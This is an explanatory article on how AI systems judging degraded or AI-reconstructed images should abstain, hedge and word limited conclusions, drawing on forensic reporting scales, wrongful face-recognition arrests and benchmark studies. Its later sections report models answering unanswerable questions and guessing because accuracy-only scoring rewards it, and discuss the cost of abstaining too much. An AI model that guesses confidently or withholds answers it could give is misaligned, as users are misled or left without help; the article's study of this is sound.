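2. On separate examples, the developer sets the highest threshold that keeps the loss of right answers within a chosen budget, such as none or 0.5% of answerable questions.
3. If a new question scores below the threshold, the system replaces the model's answer with "none of the above".

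The system can veto an answer but can't replace it with another, so it never changes a right answer to a wrong one among the real options. It also can't correct mistakes on answerable questions.

Zhang tested it on 5,626 answerable questions and 5,052 unanswerable ones. The unanswerable questions lacked the right option, had options that didn't fit the question, or came with the wrong picture.

| Method | Correct abstentions on unanswerable questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers corrected |
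|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6% | – | – |
| ReFrain, no losses allowed in setting the threshold | 61.9% | 0 | 0 |
| ReFrain, 0.5% budget | 74.1% | 8 | 0 |
| The same program with its default threshold | 92.2% | 298 | 0 |
| Retraining the model on abstention examples | 87.5% | 140 | 33 |

ReFrain is attractive for a system already in use, whose users rely on particular answers. But preserving nearly every right answer also lets through more wrong ones. Compared with the no-loss setting, the default threshold loses 298 more right answers but prevents about 1,530 wrong answers to unanswerable questions. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong answer scores −4, the default threshold gives up 298 points and avoids losing about 6,100. With this scoring, it is better whenever unanswerable questions make up more than about 4% of all questions.

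Zhang also froze the method and tested it on new questions about scientific diagrams. With the 0.5% budget, it abstained correctly on 66% of the unanswerable questions and lost no right answers on the 912 answerable ones. Retraining abstained correctly 4.9 percentage points more often. It also lost four right answers and corrected five wrong ones. Neither test used blurred or dark pictures, and a program that has learned to detect a missing option or a mismatched picture may not detect that a face is too dark to recognise.

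### Asking for more, or answering less

Silence is often the least useful way to abstain. If the model's answer about the jacket has a 55% chance of being right, answering loses 1.25 points on average and saying nothing gains none. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the owner can still export the original frame, and that the model would then be right 95% of the time. Asking for it is worth

0.70 × (0.95 − 0.05 × 4) − 0.10 = 0.425

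where 0.10 is the cost of the owner's time. The request should be specific, such as "Please export the ten seconds before he reaches the counter", since "a better picture" may bring back an AI-sharpened copy of the same one.

The system can also answer a coarser question. If it assigns 55% to navy, 30% to black, 10% to grey and 5% to brown, it can report a dark jacket, meaning navy or black, with 85% confidence. Whether it should do so depends on the value of the vaguer answer and the penalty for a mistake. If a correct "dark" is worth half a point to the police and a mistake still loses 4 points, the threshold rises to 89%, and the system should abstain. If a mistake loses only 2 points, the threshold is 80%, and it should answer.

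When no general word covers the possibilities, the system can list them. For an amount on a photocopied invoice, it could answer "1,300 or 1,800," so an accountant knows which digit to check. Conformal prediction produces such lists, and they contain the correct answer at a measured rate, provided the developer set the cutoff on similarly damaged documents.

For longer descriptions, a system can check its wording against the picture. Sarkar, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Data to Say No*, used a separate image-text model to score how well a caption fit its picture, and withheld captions with low scores. A plain similarity score was unreliable, so they also used captions of similar pictures from a reference collection and compared the caption with plausible wrong ones. This improved the choice of which captions to withhold, without retraining. A system could use the same approach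 to drop individual sentences from a description of the still. But the score only measures fit to the picture, so the system would keep "a man with a scar through his eyebrow" in a description of the AI portrait, whether or not the thief had one.

### Excluding without identifying

A poor picture may rule out a suspect even when it can't identify the thief. Suppose a still shows the thief's bare left forearm with no visible tattoo, but the suspect has had a large, dark tattoo there for years. If the camera would have shown that tattoo 98% of the time, a still without it is only 2% as likely if the suspect was the thief as it is if the thief had no tattoo there. A 50% probability that the suspect was the thief would then fall to about 2%.

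Identifying someone takes far more evidence than excluding him. The system can exclude a suspect based on one difference that would be impossible if he were the thief, but to identify him it needs information on how rare the matching features are. If the thief and another suspect both have untattooed forearms, they match, but so do most men. Even a feature shared by only one man in 20 would leave 50 candidates among 1,000.

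The exclusion also depends on what the damage could have hidden. If the blur would have hidden the tattoo 70% of the time, not seeing it lowers a 50% chance of a match only to about 41%. *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts* describes the same condition for fingerprints, where examiners look for differences that can't be explained by how the mark was recorded. The feature must also be stable. A different haircut a week later is weak evidence of a different person, and a different jacket is even weaker evidence.

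Exclusions aren't automatically the safer answer. In a palm print study cited in the Interpol review, examiners made false identifications in 0.7% of comparisons between prints from different people, but false exclusions in 9.5% of comparisons between prints from the same person. According to the review, examiners' thresholds favour avoiding false identifications over avoiding false exclusions. A false exclusion can clear the culprit and direct suspicion at the remaining suspects.

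Reconstructions can be unreliable grounds for either suspecting or clearing someone. The AI portrait has green eyes because the generator had to choose a colour, so they are no reason to suspect a green-eyed man or to clear a brown-eyed one. The sketch may have a narrow nose only because the artist had to draw some kind of nose. AI sharpening can also remove real details, because restorers that favour common features tend to remove unusual marks. The sharpened arm might be smooth where the original frame showed the edge of a tattoo.

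The witness's own description can still help rule out a suspect. If the artist's notes show that the customer described a very tall, bald man before anyone suggested those features, that is some evidence against a short man with long hair. Its strength depends on how well the customer saw and remembered the thief, not on the quality of the drawing.

### The costs of abstaining too much

A system that never answers makes no mistakes, but it doesn't help anyone. If a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −4 and no answer 0, withholding an answer that is 90% likely to be right loses half a point on average. People who get no answer may turn to something worse, such as an image generator that will draw them a face. Chow's rule can account for this harm by giving abstention a negative value, which lowers the threshold for answering, but someone has to estimate that value. Developers seldom hear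 about leads the system didn't offer, though they do hear about false accusations.

Forensic scientists have had a similar argument about "inconclusive" decisions. *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science* cites Dror and Langenburg, who argued in 2019 that examiners shouldn't have this option when the evidence is sufficient for a conclusion, because it offers an "easy way out". But sufficiency is hard to judge, and examiners often disagree about it. Written limits for each question, based on tests, would at least let others check whether an examiner or a system abstained too readily.

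Treating an inconclusive result as neutral can also harm an innocent suspect. In *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, 228 firearms examiners judged whether pairs of cartridge cases had been fired by the same gun, and they reached inconclusive decisions more often when the guns were different. If, for illustration, the rates were 50% for different-gun pairs and 20% for same-gun pairs, an inconclusive result would lower the probability of a same-gun match from an even chance to 29%. A court that treated the result as neutral would ignore this evidence in the suspect's favour. The remedy is to measure how often examiners abstain in each situation and report what an abstention implies.

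Abstention can also help some groups much more than others. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, tested this on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. Raising the confidence threshold improved average accuracy on all five. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, when the model answered only the half of the questions it was most confident about, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% for the group with the second-lowest accuracy, but only from 65% to 75% for the group with the lowest. In a test of recognising hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system abstained more.

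Raising the confidence threshold for answering can lower accuracy for some groups when a model relies on a misleading shortcut. For instance, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model may learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It can then be wrong with high confidence about untreated patients, who have the fluid but no tube. A higher threshold removes low-confidence answers but keeps these errors. When Jones and colleagues trained models to have similar accuracy across groups before any abstention, raising the threshold improved accuracy for every group. That training needs group labels, which developers may not have.

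Coverage can differ between users even when accuracy is equal. A shop with a cheap camera and poor lighting will get fewer answers than one with good equipment, and the owner may reasonably find this unfair. Lowering the threshold for dark frames would equalise coverage, but it would also give that owner more wrong answers, each of which loses 2.5 points in the earlier example. Better lighting, other frames or a human reviewer would help more.

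If a model is less reliable on some people's faces even when the pictures are equally clear, abstention protects those people from some errors but also denies them a service that a better model could provide. Developers can find out whether the model or the picture quality is the problem by comparing how often the model answers for each group on pictures of the same quality.

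## Wording a limited conclusion

A system that has decided to report only a dark jacket still has to choose how to word the report. The shop owner may infer more from the wording than the evidence supports, or learn too little from it to act. The owner may also repeat it to someone who never sees the picture.

### The parts of a report

A sound report on a degraded or reconstructed input answers five questions:

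1. What does the input show?
2. How did people or programs make it, as far as anyone knows?
3. What follows about the source?
4. How strongly does the evidence support that?
5. What further evidence would change the answer?

Writers can separate what an input shows from what its source was like by following *Forensic science activities* (2026), the Forensic Science Regulator's guidance for experts in England and Wales. It explains that "I found none of the material" is a fact, while "None of the material was present" may not be. A writer describing the still would therefore write "I can see no logo on the jacket" rather than "The jacket had no logo".

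The guidance also separates questions about the source of a trace from questions about what someone did and whether it was a crime. A perfect match between the still and a neighbour's photograph would show that the neighbour stood at the counter, but not that he took the phone. A court would have to decide whether he committed theft.

How a system should express the strength of its conclusion depends on the question. For a jacket colour, it can give the percentage of similar answers that were right in tests. For a comparison with a suspect, it should give a likelihood ratio, because the probability that he is the thief also depends on evidence the system hasn't seen. NIST's *Communicating forensic findings* quotes European guidelines under which experts should similarly assess the value of their findings without giving an opinion on the competing accounts.

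### Answers for the four pictures

Suppose the user asks of each picture who the man is and what he looked like. For the exported still, a good answer might read:

> The frame shows a man in a dark jacket, but his face is too blurred to compare with anyone's. The owner says the frame comes straight from the shop's recorder, but I can't check that. The jacket was probably navy or black, though I can't reliably tell which. In tests on similar dim frames, answers like "navy or black" were right about 85% of the time. The ten seconds before he reaches the counter may show him in better light, so it would help if you could export those.

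An overconfident answer would be:

> The thief is a clean-shaven man in his thirties wearing a navy jacket.

The model gave navy only a 55% chance, and the blur would hide both stubble and wrinkles. An emptily hedged answer has the opposite fault:

> The image quality is limited, so any conclusion is tentative. The man may be wearing a dark jacket, but other colours are possible.

Nothing in it is false, but the owner can't tell whether the chance of a dark jacket is 50% or 99%. The same words would fit almost any photograph, so they are no more informative than a confidence score that never changes.

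For the forwarded copy:

> This appears to be a copy of the exported still that a messaging app shrank and recompressed. I have relied on the still and don't count the copy as separate evidence. The copy has a pale mark on the chest that the still lacks. Compression or the phone's sharpening could have produced the mark, so I wouldn't report a logo. I would reconsider if the mark also appears in other frames from the recorder.

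For the sketch:

> The drawing shows a thin man with short hair and a narrow nose. An artist drew it from the description of a customer who saw the thief at dusk. The artist noted a thin face and short hair, but also that the customer hardly saw the nose, so its shape may be the artist's guess. The thief may well have been thin with short hair, but I have no test results to justify a percentage. A man's resemblance to this drawing is very weak evidence that he is the thief. A clearer frame would help more than a closer comparison with the drawing.

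For the AI portrait:

> The portrait shows a man with green eyes and a scar through his left eyebrow. An image generator made it from the sketch, and neither feature is in the artist's notes, so the portrait is no evidence that the thief had them. I don't name people from pictures, and this one couldn't identify him even if I did. I'd advise against running a face search with it or publishing it as a likeness. The instructions given to the generator might show whether the customer mentioned a scar.

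The last answer gives both reasons for declining, the rule and the lack of evidence. It also has to be the bluntest of the four, because a photorealistic portrait looks more certain than a sketch.

### Turning likelihood ratios into words

Forensic laboratories often translate likelihood ratios into set phrases. The regulator's guidance has one such *verbal scale*. Morrison, Bali and colleagues (2025), in *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?*, a review of research on how lay people understand these ratios, give two more, based on the European guideline. The table shows how each scale would express the same ratio:

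| Likelihood ratio | Regulator: the findings are … if A were true | European-based scale: the findings are … if A were true | European-based scale: support for A over B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no more probable | slightly more probable | weak |
| 5 | slightly more probable | slightly more probable | weak |
| 50 | more probable | more probable | moderate |
| 500 | much more probable | appreciably more probable | moderately strong |
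| 5,000 | very much more probable | much more probable | strong |

"Much more probable" means hundreds of times more probable on one scale and thousands of times on another. A ratio of 2, roughly what the 2013 sketch searches gave for appearing on the candidate list, is slight evidence on the European-based scale. On the regulator's scale, the same ratio doesn't help to decide between the two accounts, although experts may use judgement near the boundary.

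The regulator prefers a number, rounded to at most two significant figures, where good data exist. An expert with limited data gives an order of magnitude and the matching phrase. An expert with only experience to rely on gives just the phrase and states that other experts may well differ. Nobody should work backwards from a phrase to a number. An AI system with no tested likelihood ratio is in a worse position than the experienced expert, and shouldn't choose "much more probable" just because it sounds right.

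### Inconclusive, unsuitable and excluded

An input is *unsuitable for comparison* if, before looking at the suspect's photograph, the examiner decides that the input lacks the detail needed. The face in the exported still is unsuitable, and saying so implies nothing about any suspect. The same frame may be suitable for judging the jacket.

A result is *inconclusive* if the examiner made the comparison and the findings didn't favour either account strongly enough. For example, another frame might show the thief's ear, but with an outline about as probable whether or not the ear is the suspect's. Readers may take "inconclusive" to mean a near match, so the report should state what the examiner compared and what was missing.

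*Excluded* means the examiner found a difference between the suspect and the thief that couldn't plausibly exist if they were the same person, such as a large permanent tattoo on the suspect's arm when the thief's arm is clearly bare in the frame. The regulator treats an exclusion as an opinion and requires the report to indicate its uncertainty.

Under the guidance, examiners should also tell the client when a method can't address a question at all, meaning that the likelihood ratio would be about 1 whatever they observed. For example, a pencil sketch can't be used to determine the colour of a thief's eyes.

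### Objections to verbal scales

Morrison and colleagues quote a review by Eldridge, which found that jurors vary widely in how they interpret verbal expressions but tend to rank them in roughly the right order. SWGDAM, an American working group on DNA analysis, replies in its guidelines that scales are conventions, and that a shared one at least makes laboratories use the same words for the same numbers. The regulator also recommends printing the whole scale so that readers can see where a phrase falls on it.

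Stating the strength of evidence as a number doesn't clearly lead people to give it the right weight. Researchers measure that weight by the *effective likelihood ratio*, the odds a person gives after hearing the evidence divided by the odds they gave before. A juror who moves from a probability of 10% to 50% has an effective ratio of 9. If the expert had reported a ratio of one million, the juror should have moved to more than 99.99%. In the studies that Morrison and colleagues reviewed, a reported ratio of one million often produced a median effective ratio below 10. In one experiment, a reported ratio of 100 produced a median effective ratio below 10 whether people received it as a number, as a "1 in 100" chance of a random match, or as a phrase.

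Some of this discounting may be reasonable. If a laboratory mixes up samples and reports a false match once in 1,000 cases, its report can't justify a ratio much above 1,000, even if it states a higher one. But such errors don't explain why people discount a ratio of 100 so heavily. In another experiment, people gave about the same answers for ratios of 5 and 55, and higher but similar answers for 550, 5,500 and 550,000. Readers may therefore not distinguish between all the steps on a five- or seven-step scale.

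A more serious objection is that readers mistake the strength of evidence for the probability of guilt, an error called the *prosecutor's fallacy*. Suppose 1,000 men could equally well have been the thief, and a comparison gives one of them a ratio of 50. The findings are "more probable" if he is the thief, but the probability that he is the thief is only about 5%. "Moderate support" for his being the thief is even easier to misread this way, because it doesn't mention the probability of the findings.

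The usual reply is to word the conclusion as a likelihood ratio and add a warning. The regulator's warning explains that findings can be more probable under one account without that account being the more likely. This is logically sound, but Morrison and colleagues found no study that had tested phrases like "more probable if". In one experiment that tested an explanation of likelihood ratios, 7 of the 232 people who heard it then updated their beliefs correctly, compared with 2 of the 272 who didn't hear it. These counts exclude people who began at even odds, for whom correct reasoning and the prosecutor's fallacy give the same answer.

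Some people who read that findings give "weak or limited" support to an account take this as evidence against it. Morrison and colleagues note this *weak-evidence effect* for the phrase, but not for the equivalent ratios, 4.5 and 5.5. When the ratio is small, a report should therefore give the number alongside the phrase, if the data support a number.

### How readers respond to a model's uncertainty

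Readers of AI answers have a similar problem, because they see the text but usually not the model's internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers and colleagues tested whether people's confidence in answers from three language models matched accuracy as well as the models' own confidence did. When people read the models' ordinary explanations, their confidence was less well calibrated than the models', and they were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

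Steyvers and colleagues then took explanations that expressed different degrees of certainty and selected those whose wording matched the model's internal confidence. Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although people's calibration generally remained worse than the models'. They applied this selection to results they had already collected, so it shows what matched wording could achieve rather than how a working system performed. The approach also depends on internal confidence being informative. For a small model like Ferdous's in severe low light, matched wording would have passed on the model's false confidence.

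The effect of a hedge can depend on whether it is in the first person. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarises a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues on AI answers to search questions. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but", made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, and made their own answers more accurate. Impersonal hedges, such as "it's unclear, but", had no significant effect on confidence or willingness to act. In a 2025 word game, people were more satisfied with plain advice than with advice containing added hedges or expressions of certainty. Tuning a model for user satisfaction could therefore remove useful warnings.

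In both experiments, the hedges appeared whether or not the answer was correct. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested the effect of hedging every incorrect contribution and no correct ones. People's acceptance of incorrect contributions fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of correct ones fell only from 79% to 74%.

The results were much less clear when the system placed its own hedges, 69% of which fell on errors:

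| Contribution | Accepted without hedging | Accepted with the system's own hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and hedged | 57% | 41% |
| Correct, but hedged | 87% | 49% |
| Wrong, and not hedged | 56% | 62% |

The overall difference in the paper between this version and the one without hedges was not significant, so the figures are only suggestive. They are consistent with a plausible worry that misplaced hedges make people reject good answers, and that an answer without a hedge may look safer once others have one. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, therefore matters as much for wording as for abstention.

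Other signals can counteract a hedge. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they supported a claim only weakly. It also notes that experiments usually isolate one cue, while real conversations mix many. An answer about the AI portrait that cites five web pages on eyebrow scars might seem well supported, even though none of the pages is about the thief.

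### When someone passes the answer on

Suppose the owner reads that the jacket was probably navy or black and tells a neighbour, "The AI thinks it was navy." The neighbour writes in a local group that the thief wore a navy jacket. A week later, another user asks a chatbot about the theft, and it presents the post as a witness report. Like the forwarded still, the post is a copy. It contains no new evidence about the thief, and it leaves out the 85%, the alternative colour and the fact that a model was the source.

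Anyone who has both the original answer and the post may count the same evidence twice. A finding with a likelihood ratio of 4 raises a 20% probability to 50%. Counting it again raises the probability to 80% without any new evidence.

Legal files can lose qualifications in the same way. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, sued several police agencies in 2026 over his arrest after a false face recognition match. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) in his case alleges that the warrant application omitted the low quality of the probe image and a search of number-plate records indicating that his vehicles weren't in the county around the day of the incident. A judge who reads such an application can't discount the match for poor image quality that it doesn't mention.

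The match itself can also be left out. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes how a case may rest on a vehicle, seized property or a confession, with no mention of the software that first pointed to the defendant. The later evidence may be genuine, but the defence can't challenge the software's match if it doesn't know there was one.

A limit on a finding is harder to lose when it is in the same phrase as the finding. "A portrait that software invented from a sketch shows a scar" is clumsy, but anyone who shortens it has to remove the warning deliberately. A caveat in the final paragraph is lost when someone quotes only the first paragraph. A warning about a picture belongs inside the image, where a screenshot will usually include it.

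### The label "investigative lead only"

Police forces and software companies often label face recognition results "investigative lead only". This means officers may use a result to decide whom to investigate, but need other evidence before they arrest or search anyone. The regulator's guidance has a similar category, the *investigative opinion*, which offers possible explanations without indicating how strong the evidence is. When officers use the label as intended, they can benefit from a search even though any given candidate is usually the wrong person.

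It works only if officers carry out the check. Alain Vizcay Osorio was arrested in Kentucky in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank. His complaint states that the Florence police department's policy allowed face recognition only as a source of leads. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in November 2026 to dismiss his suit against the detective. The judge wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling doesn't decide whether the detective is liable.

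Angela Lipps spent six months in jail after software linked her to bank fraud, as Ratanpal (2026) reports in *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest*. Her complaint alleges that police in Fargo, North Dakota, treated the match as grounds for arrest without corroborating it. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. That count includes only the cases that became public, and nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without knowing how many searches police ran.

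People can also pass on a result without the warning that came with it. In a Cleveland murder case, police used Clearview AI, whose software carries a notice that its results are inadmissible in court. Biometric Update's *Ohio case could redefine legal standards for police use of facial recognition* reports that officers obtained a search warrant without telling the judge about the software, and found a gun they said was the murder weapon. The trial judge compared the match to an anonymous tip, which isn't enough for a warrant by itself, and threw out the evidence. Prosecutors appealed.

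Written rules now often state explicitly what the label implies. A policy template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that face recognition doesn't by itself establish probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest or a search warrant. Indiana's 2026 law goes further by restricting lineups that follow a match.

The law doesn't always help someone arrested by mistake. Detroit police jailed Porcha Woodruff for ten hours in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and later admitted that she was the wrong suspect. Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest* (2025) reports that a federal judge called the arrest troubling but dismissed her suit because her lawyer hadn't shown a lack of probable cause. The ACLU (2024) had argued in a brief filed in the case that a witness's identification is inherently suggestive when it rests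 solely on a search result. Detroit has since changed how it uses facial recognition.

Even independent corroboration can be too weak. Suppose a man found by searching with the sketch has a 5% chance of being the thief. Police then learn that he owns a dark jacket, which is about twice as likely for the thief as for another man. His chance rises only to about 10%. If phone records instead place him outside the shop at the time, which is 90 times as likely for the thief, it rises to about 83%. Both findings come from outside the sketch, so a rule that requires only "corroboration" would accept either. A more useful label would give the 5% chance and name the kind of evidence officers need before they act.

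## Testing a system on degraded and secondhand inputs

A system can honestly report that answers like "navy or black" were right about 85% of the time on dim frames only if someone has tested it on such frames. The tester needs independent knowledge of what the pictures should show, a record of how each was damaged, and a scoring rule that doesn't favour guessing.

### Originals, copies and missing answers

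The tester can use staged frames like those for correcting confidence, provided they played no part in the correction. For the question "What colour is the man's jacket?", a set of versions made from one frame might look like this:

| Version | How the tester made it | What a good system does |
|---|---|---|
| Original | sharp frame in full light | answers "navy" |
| Mild copy | forwarded once through the messaging app | answers "navy" |
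| Severe copy | darkened, then forwarded twice | answers, gives a coarser answer or abstains, depending on what survived |
| Answer removed | a grey block covers the jacket | abstains |
| Misleading reconstruction | AI editing turned the jacket black | on learning of the editing, doesn't claim that the real jacket was black |

Because all five versions come from one frame, a difference between the answers can't come from one jacket being harder to judge than another. Pairing each copy with its original also gives a more precise estimate from a small test. Suppose a system gets 80 of 100 originals right but only 70 of 100 copies. If the copies came from different photographs, the 95% interval for the drop would run from about −2 to 22 points, so there might be no drop. If each copy has its own original in the test, the tester can count the pairs in which only one answer was right. If that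 was the original in 12 pairs and the copy in 2, the interval narrows to about 3 to 17 points.

The marking key for the version with the answer removed must be "can't tell" rather than "navy". Otherwise a system that guesses among four equally common colours gets about a quarter of these items right, and a system that abstains gets none.

The tester should give the system the misleading reconstruction twice, once with its provenance and once without. Nothing else differs between the runs, so a consistent change in confidence shows that the system uses provenance.

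### Real damage, skilled people and unfamiliar pictures

Simulated damage lets the tester set the severity exactly, but it may miss how blur, noise and compression combine in a real dusk recording. To get real damage with known answers, the tester can place a good camera beside the shop's ceiling camera, record the same staged scenes with both, and use the good camera's recording to check the system's answers about the ceiling camera's pictures. For sketches, volunteers should see a person briefly and describe the face to an artist a couple of days later, because a sketch drawn while looking at the face or a photo would not reflect memory loss.

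Skilled people should then answer the same questions from the same files, with the same option to say they can't tell. If they succeed where the system fails, the picture contained the answer. The answer may still be there even if they fail too. ArcFace could match faces with 10 pixels between the eyes when people could only guess, so the tester should also try the best specialised program available before treating an answer as lost.

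The pictures should be new and unpublished. A model may recognise a famous photograph through heavy blur and recall its caption from training, so the test would measure memory. Asking the questions without any picture helps check for this. If the answers are four equally common colours, guessing should get about 25 of 100 right and very rarely more than 35. A system that gets 45 right is getting some answers from the wording of the questions or from memory.

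### How much 100 items can show

For a system that gets a share p of n independent items right, an approximate 95% interval for its true accuracy is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

If a system gets 80 of 100 items right, the normal approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 88% for its accuracy. The Wilson method, which is safer near 0% and 100%, gives 71% to 87%. Another system that gets 85 right on a different 100 items is therefore not clearly better. With 800 right out of 1,000, the interval is about 77% to 82%. If the 100 items are spread evenly over five severities, each severity has only 20, far too few to support a separate accuracy figure for "dim frames".

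Items that share a picture count for less than their number. Suppose the 100 questions are about 20 pictures, five on each, and the correlation between results on the same picture is 0.5. They are then worth only about 33 independent questions:

100 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.5) ≈ 33

The interval for 80% accuracy widens to about 66% to 94%. Ren and Chandra (2026) avoid this mistake in *Target-Checked Reliability Score Refinement for Video Question Answering* by keeping all questions about one video together, both when they split the data and when they resample it to calculate intervals. They also recorded the data split, the model versions and the rule for success before running their final tests, so they could not choose a favourable rule afterwards.

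### Which measure answers which question

No single measure covers everything a user needs to know:

| Question about the system | Measure to report |
|---|---|
| How often is it right if it has to answer? | accuracy with abstention switched off |
| Can users take its confidence at face value? | calibration at each severity |
| Is its confidence higher for right answers than for wrong ones? | AUROC at each severity |
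| How many errors remain if it answers fewer cases? | risk-coverage curve |
| Does it abstain when the answer is gone? | abstention rate on unanswerable items |
| Does it withhold answers it could have given? | abstention rate on answerable items, and the share of those on which its best guess was right |

To fill in the whole table, the tester needs the system's best guess and confidence for every item, including those it would abstain on. Without the guesses, the tester can't tell whether the answers the system withheld were mostly right.

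Researchers sometimes summarize the risk-coverage curve by the area under it, where lower is better. Ren and Chandra used this area to compare ways of ranking three video models' answers. At first, they accepted a new ranking for unfamiliar videos if those videos resembled earlier ones. This led them to accept a ranking that was worse than the model's own confidence. They replaced the similarity check with a trial on labelled videos from the new collection, which lowered the average error rate at 50% coverage by about 6.5 percentage points in two final tests. The error rate at a fixed coverage is easier to use than the area because it describes a system someone could run.

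Testers also have to decide beforehand how to score hedged answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a November study of text questions, found that 75.3% of wrong answers carried no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, and the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by wording was only 0.56. Models attempted 471 answers to questions that didn't make clear what they referred to, but named an assumption or pointed out the missing context first in only 27. Counting every hedged answer as an abstention would therefore hide many errors and discard many right answers.

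### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

Suppose two systems take a test of 100 items. System A answers all of them and gets 60 right. System B answers 50 and gets 47 right.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 47 |
| Wrong | 40 | 3 |
| Abstained | 0 | 50 |
| Plain accuracy | 60% | 47% |
| Error rate among answers | 40% | 6% |
| Score with +1 for right, −4 for wrong, 0 for none | −100 | 35 |

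A has higher plain accuracy, but B scores 135 points more when each error deducts four points. A gives 50 more answers than B, 13 right and 37 wrong, so B scores higher whenever the penalty per error exceeds 13 ÷ 37, or about 0.35 points.

The score still doesn't show which model is better. If 48 of A's 50 most confident answers are right, a confidence threshold that kept only those 50 would raise its score from −100 to 40, above B's. The totals also don't show which items B abstained on. If 40 of the items were unanswerable, B may have abstained on 37 of those and on 13 of the 60 answerable ones, which is fairly good judgement. If all 100 were answerable, B left the user without half the answers they wanted.

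*Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that scoring by plain accuracy teaches models to guess when they are unsure. "I don't know" always earns zero, while any guess has some chance of earning a point, so guessing is the best policy however unsure the model is. Developers use these scores to choose training methods and models, which favours models that guess. Of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examined, nine marked answers simply as right or wrong, and one gave partial credit for expressing uncertainty.

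OpenAI's announcement of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* includes a real example similar to A and B. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The older model had slightly higher accuracy but made almost three times as many errors. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses four, o4-mini scores −276 per 100 questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores −82, so a system that never answered would beat both with a score of zero. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* proposed counting unattempted questions separately from wrong answers, but others often quote only the accuracy.

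In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) had models answer each question twice, judge whether their two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. On SimpleQA's 4,326 questions, this reduced both errors and accuracy for Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini went from about 71 right and 28 wrong per 100 questions to 61 right and 9 wrong. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject this change, but it raises Gemini's score from about −41 to 25 if each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses four.

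The experiment shows that scoring by accuracy discourages a useful remedy, but it doesn't show how much of today's guessing comes from benchmarks. The same paper proves that learning to predict text would produce some false statements even if the training text contained no errors. These errors typically involve facts that appear only once in the training text, such as an obscure person's birthday.

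Kalai and colleagues also tested the 2025 paper's suggestion of stating the scoring rule in the question. With a one-point penalty, stating the rule raised GPT-5's average score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, so the models could abstain more sensibly than they did by default. But with stated penalties of three and nine points, they still answered too often, and all four scored below zero without the agreement check. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that real users rarely specify a penalty. A test for the shop owner should therefore include prompts with and without a stated penalty, since the owner will probably just ask what colour the jacket was.

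### Unanswerable questions about pictures and documents

Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, built a test from exam questions with pictures and questions about long documents. They made some questions unanswerable by covering or darkening pictures, rewriting questions, hiding pages, changing figures or adding false captions. The test has 1,137 answerable and 942 unanswerable items. Three people checked a sample and confirmed about 98% of its "unanswerable" labels.

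They tested three models, all of which newer versions have since replaced. Under a standard prompt, which allowed abstention without drawing attention to it, each model answered more than 80% of the unanswerable questions, and every such answer counted as wrong. A second prompt warned of consequences for mistakes. The table shows each result before and after the warning:

| Model | Exams: abstained when unanswerable | Exams: right when answerable | Documents: abstained when unanswerable | Documents: right when answerable |
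|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% → 41.7% | 60.7% → 59.7% | 17.0% → 71.2% | 67.3% → 64.6% |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% → 37.2% | 68.3% → 61.8% | 2.0% → 53.5% | 62.9% → 61.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 4.0% → 18.2% | 50.0% → 47.3% | 3.6% → 37.9% | 58.2% → 59.8% |

The warning cost few right answers, so the models had evidently been answering many questions that they could recognise as doubtful. Pushing abstention further cost much more. Madhusudhan and colleagues added a second agent that checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". The counts below, calculated from their percentages for Claude on the document questions, are approximate:

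| Set-up | Answerable: right, wrong, abstained | Unanswerable: abstained, answered | Score with −4 per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 563, 260, 14 | 117, 572 | −2,770 |
| Warning | 541, 218, 78 | 491, 198 | −1,120 |
| Checking agent | 387, 95, 355 | 587, 102 | −400 |
| Warning and checking agent | 380, 80, 377 | 650, 39 | −100 |

The penalised score ranks the four set-ups in the reverse order of plain accuracy. Compared with the standard prompt, the checking agent alone removed about 165 wrong answers to answerable questions, but also about 176 right ones. It was fairly good at noticing missing evidence but poor at telling whether Claude's answers were right. Letting the agents exchange up to three rounds of comments didn't generally help.

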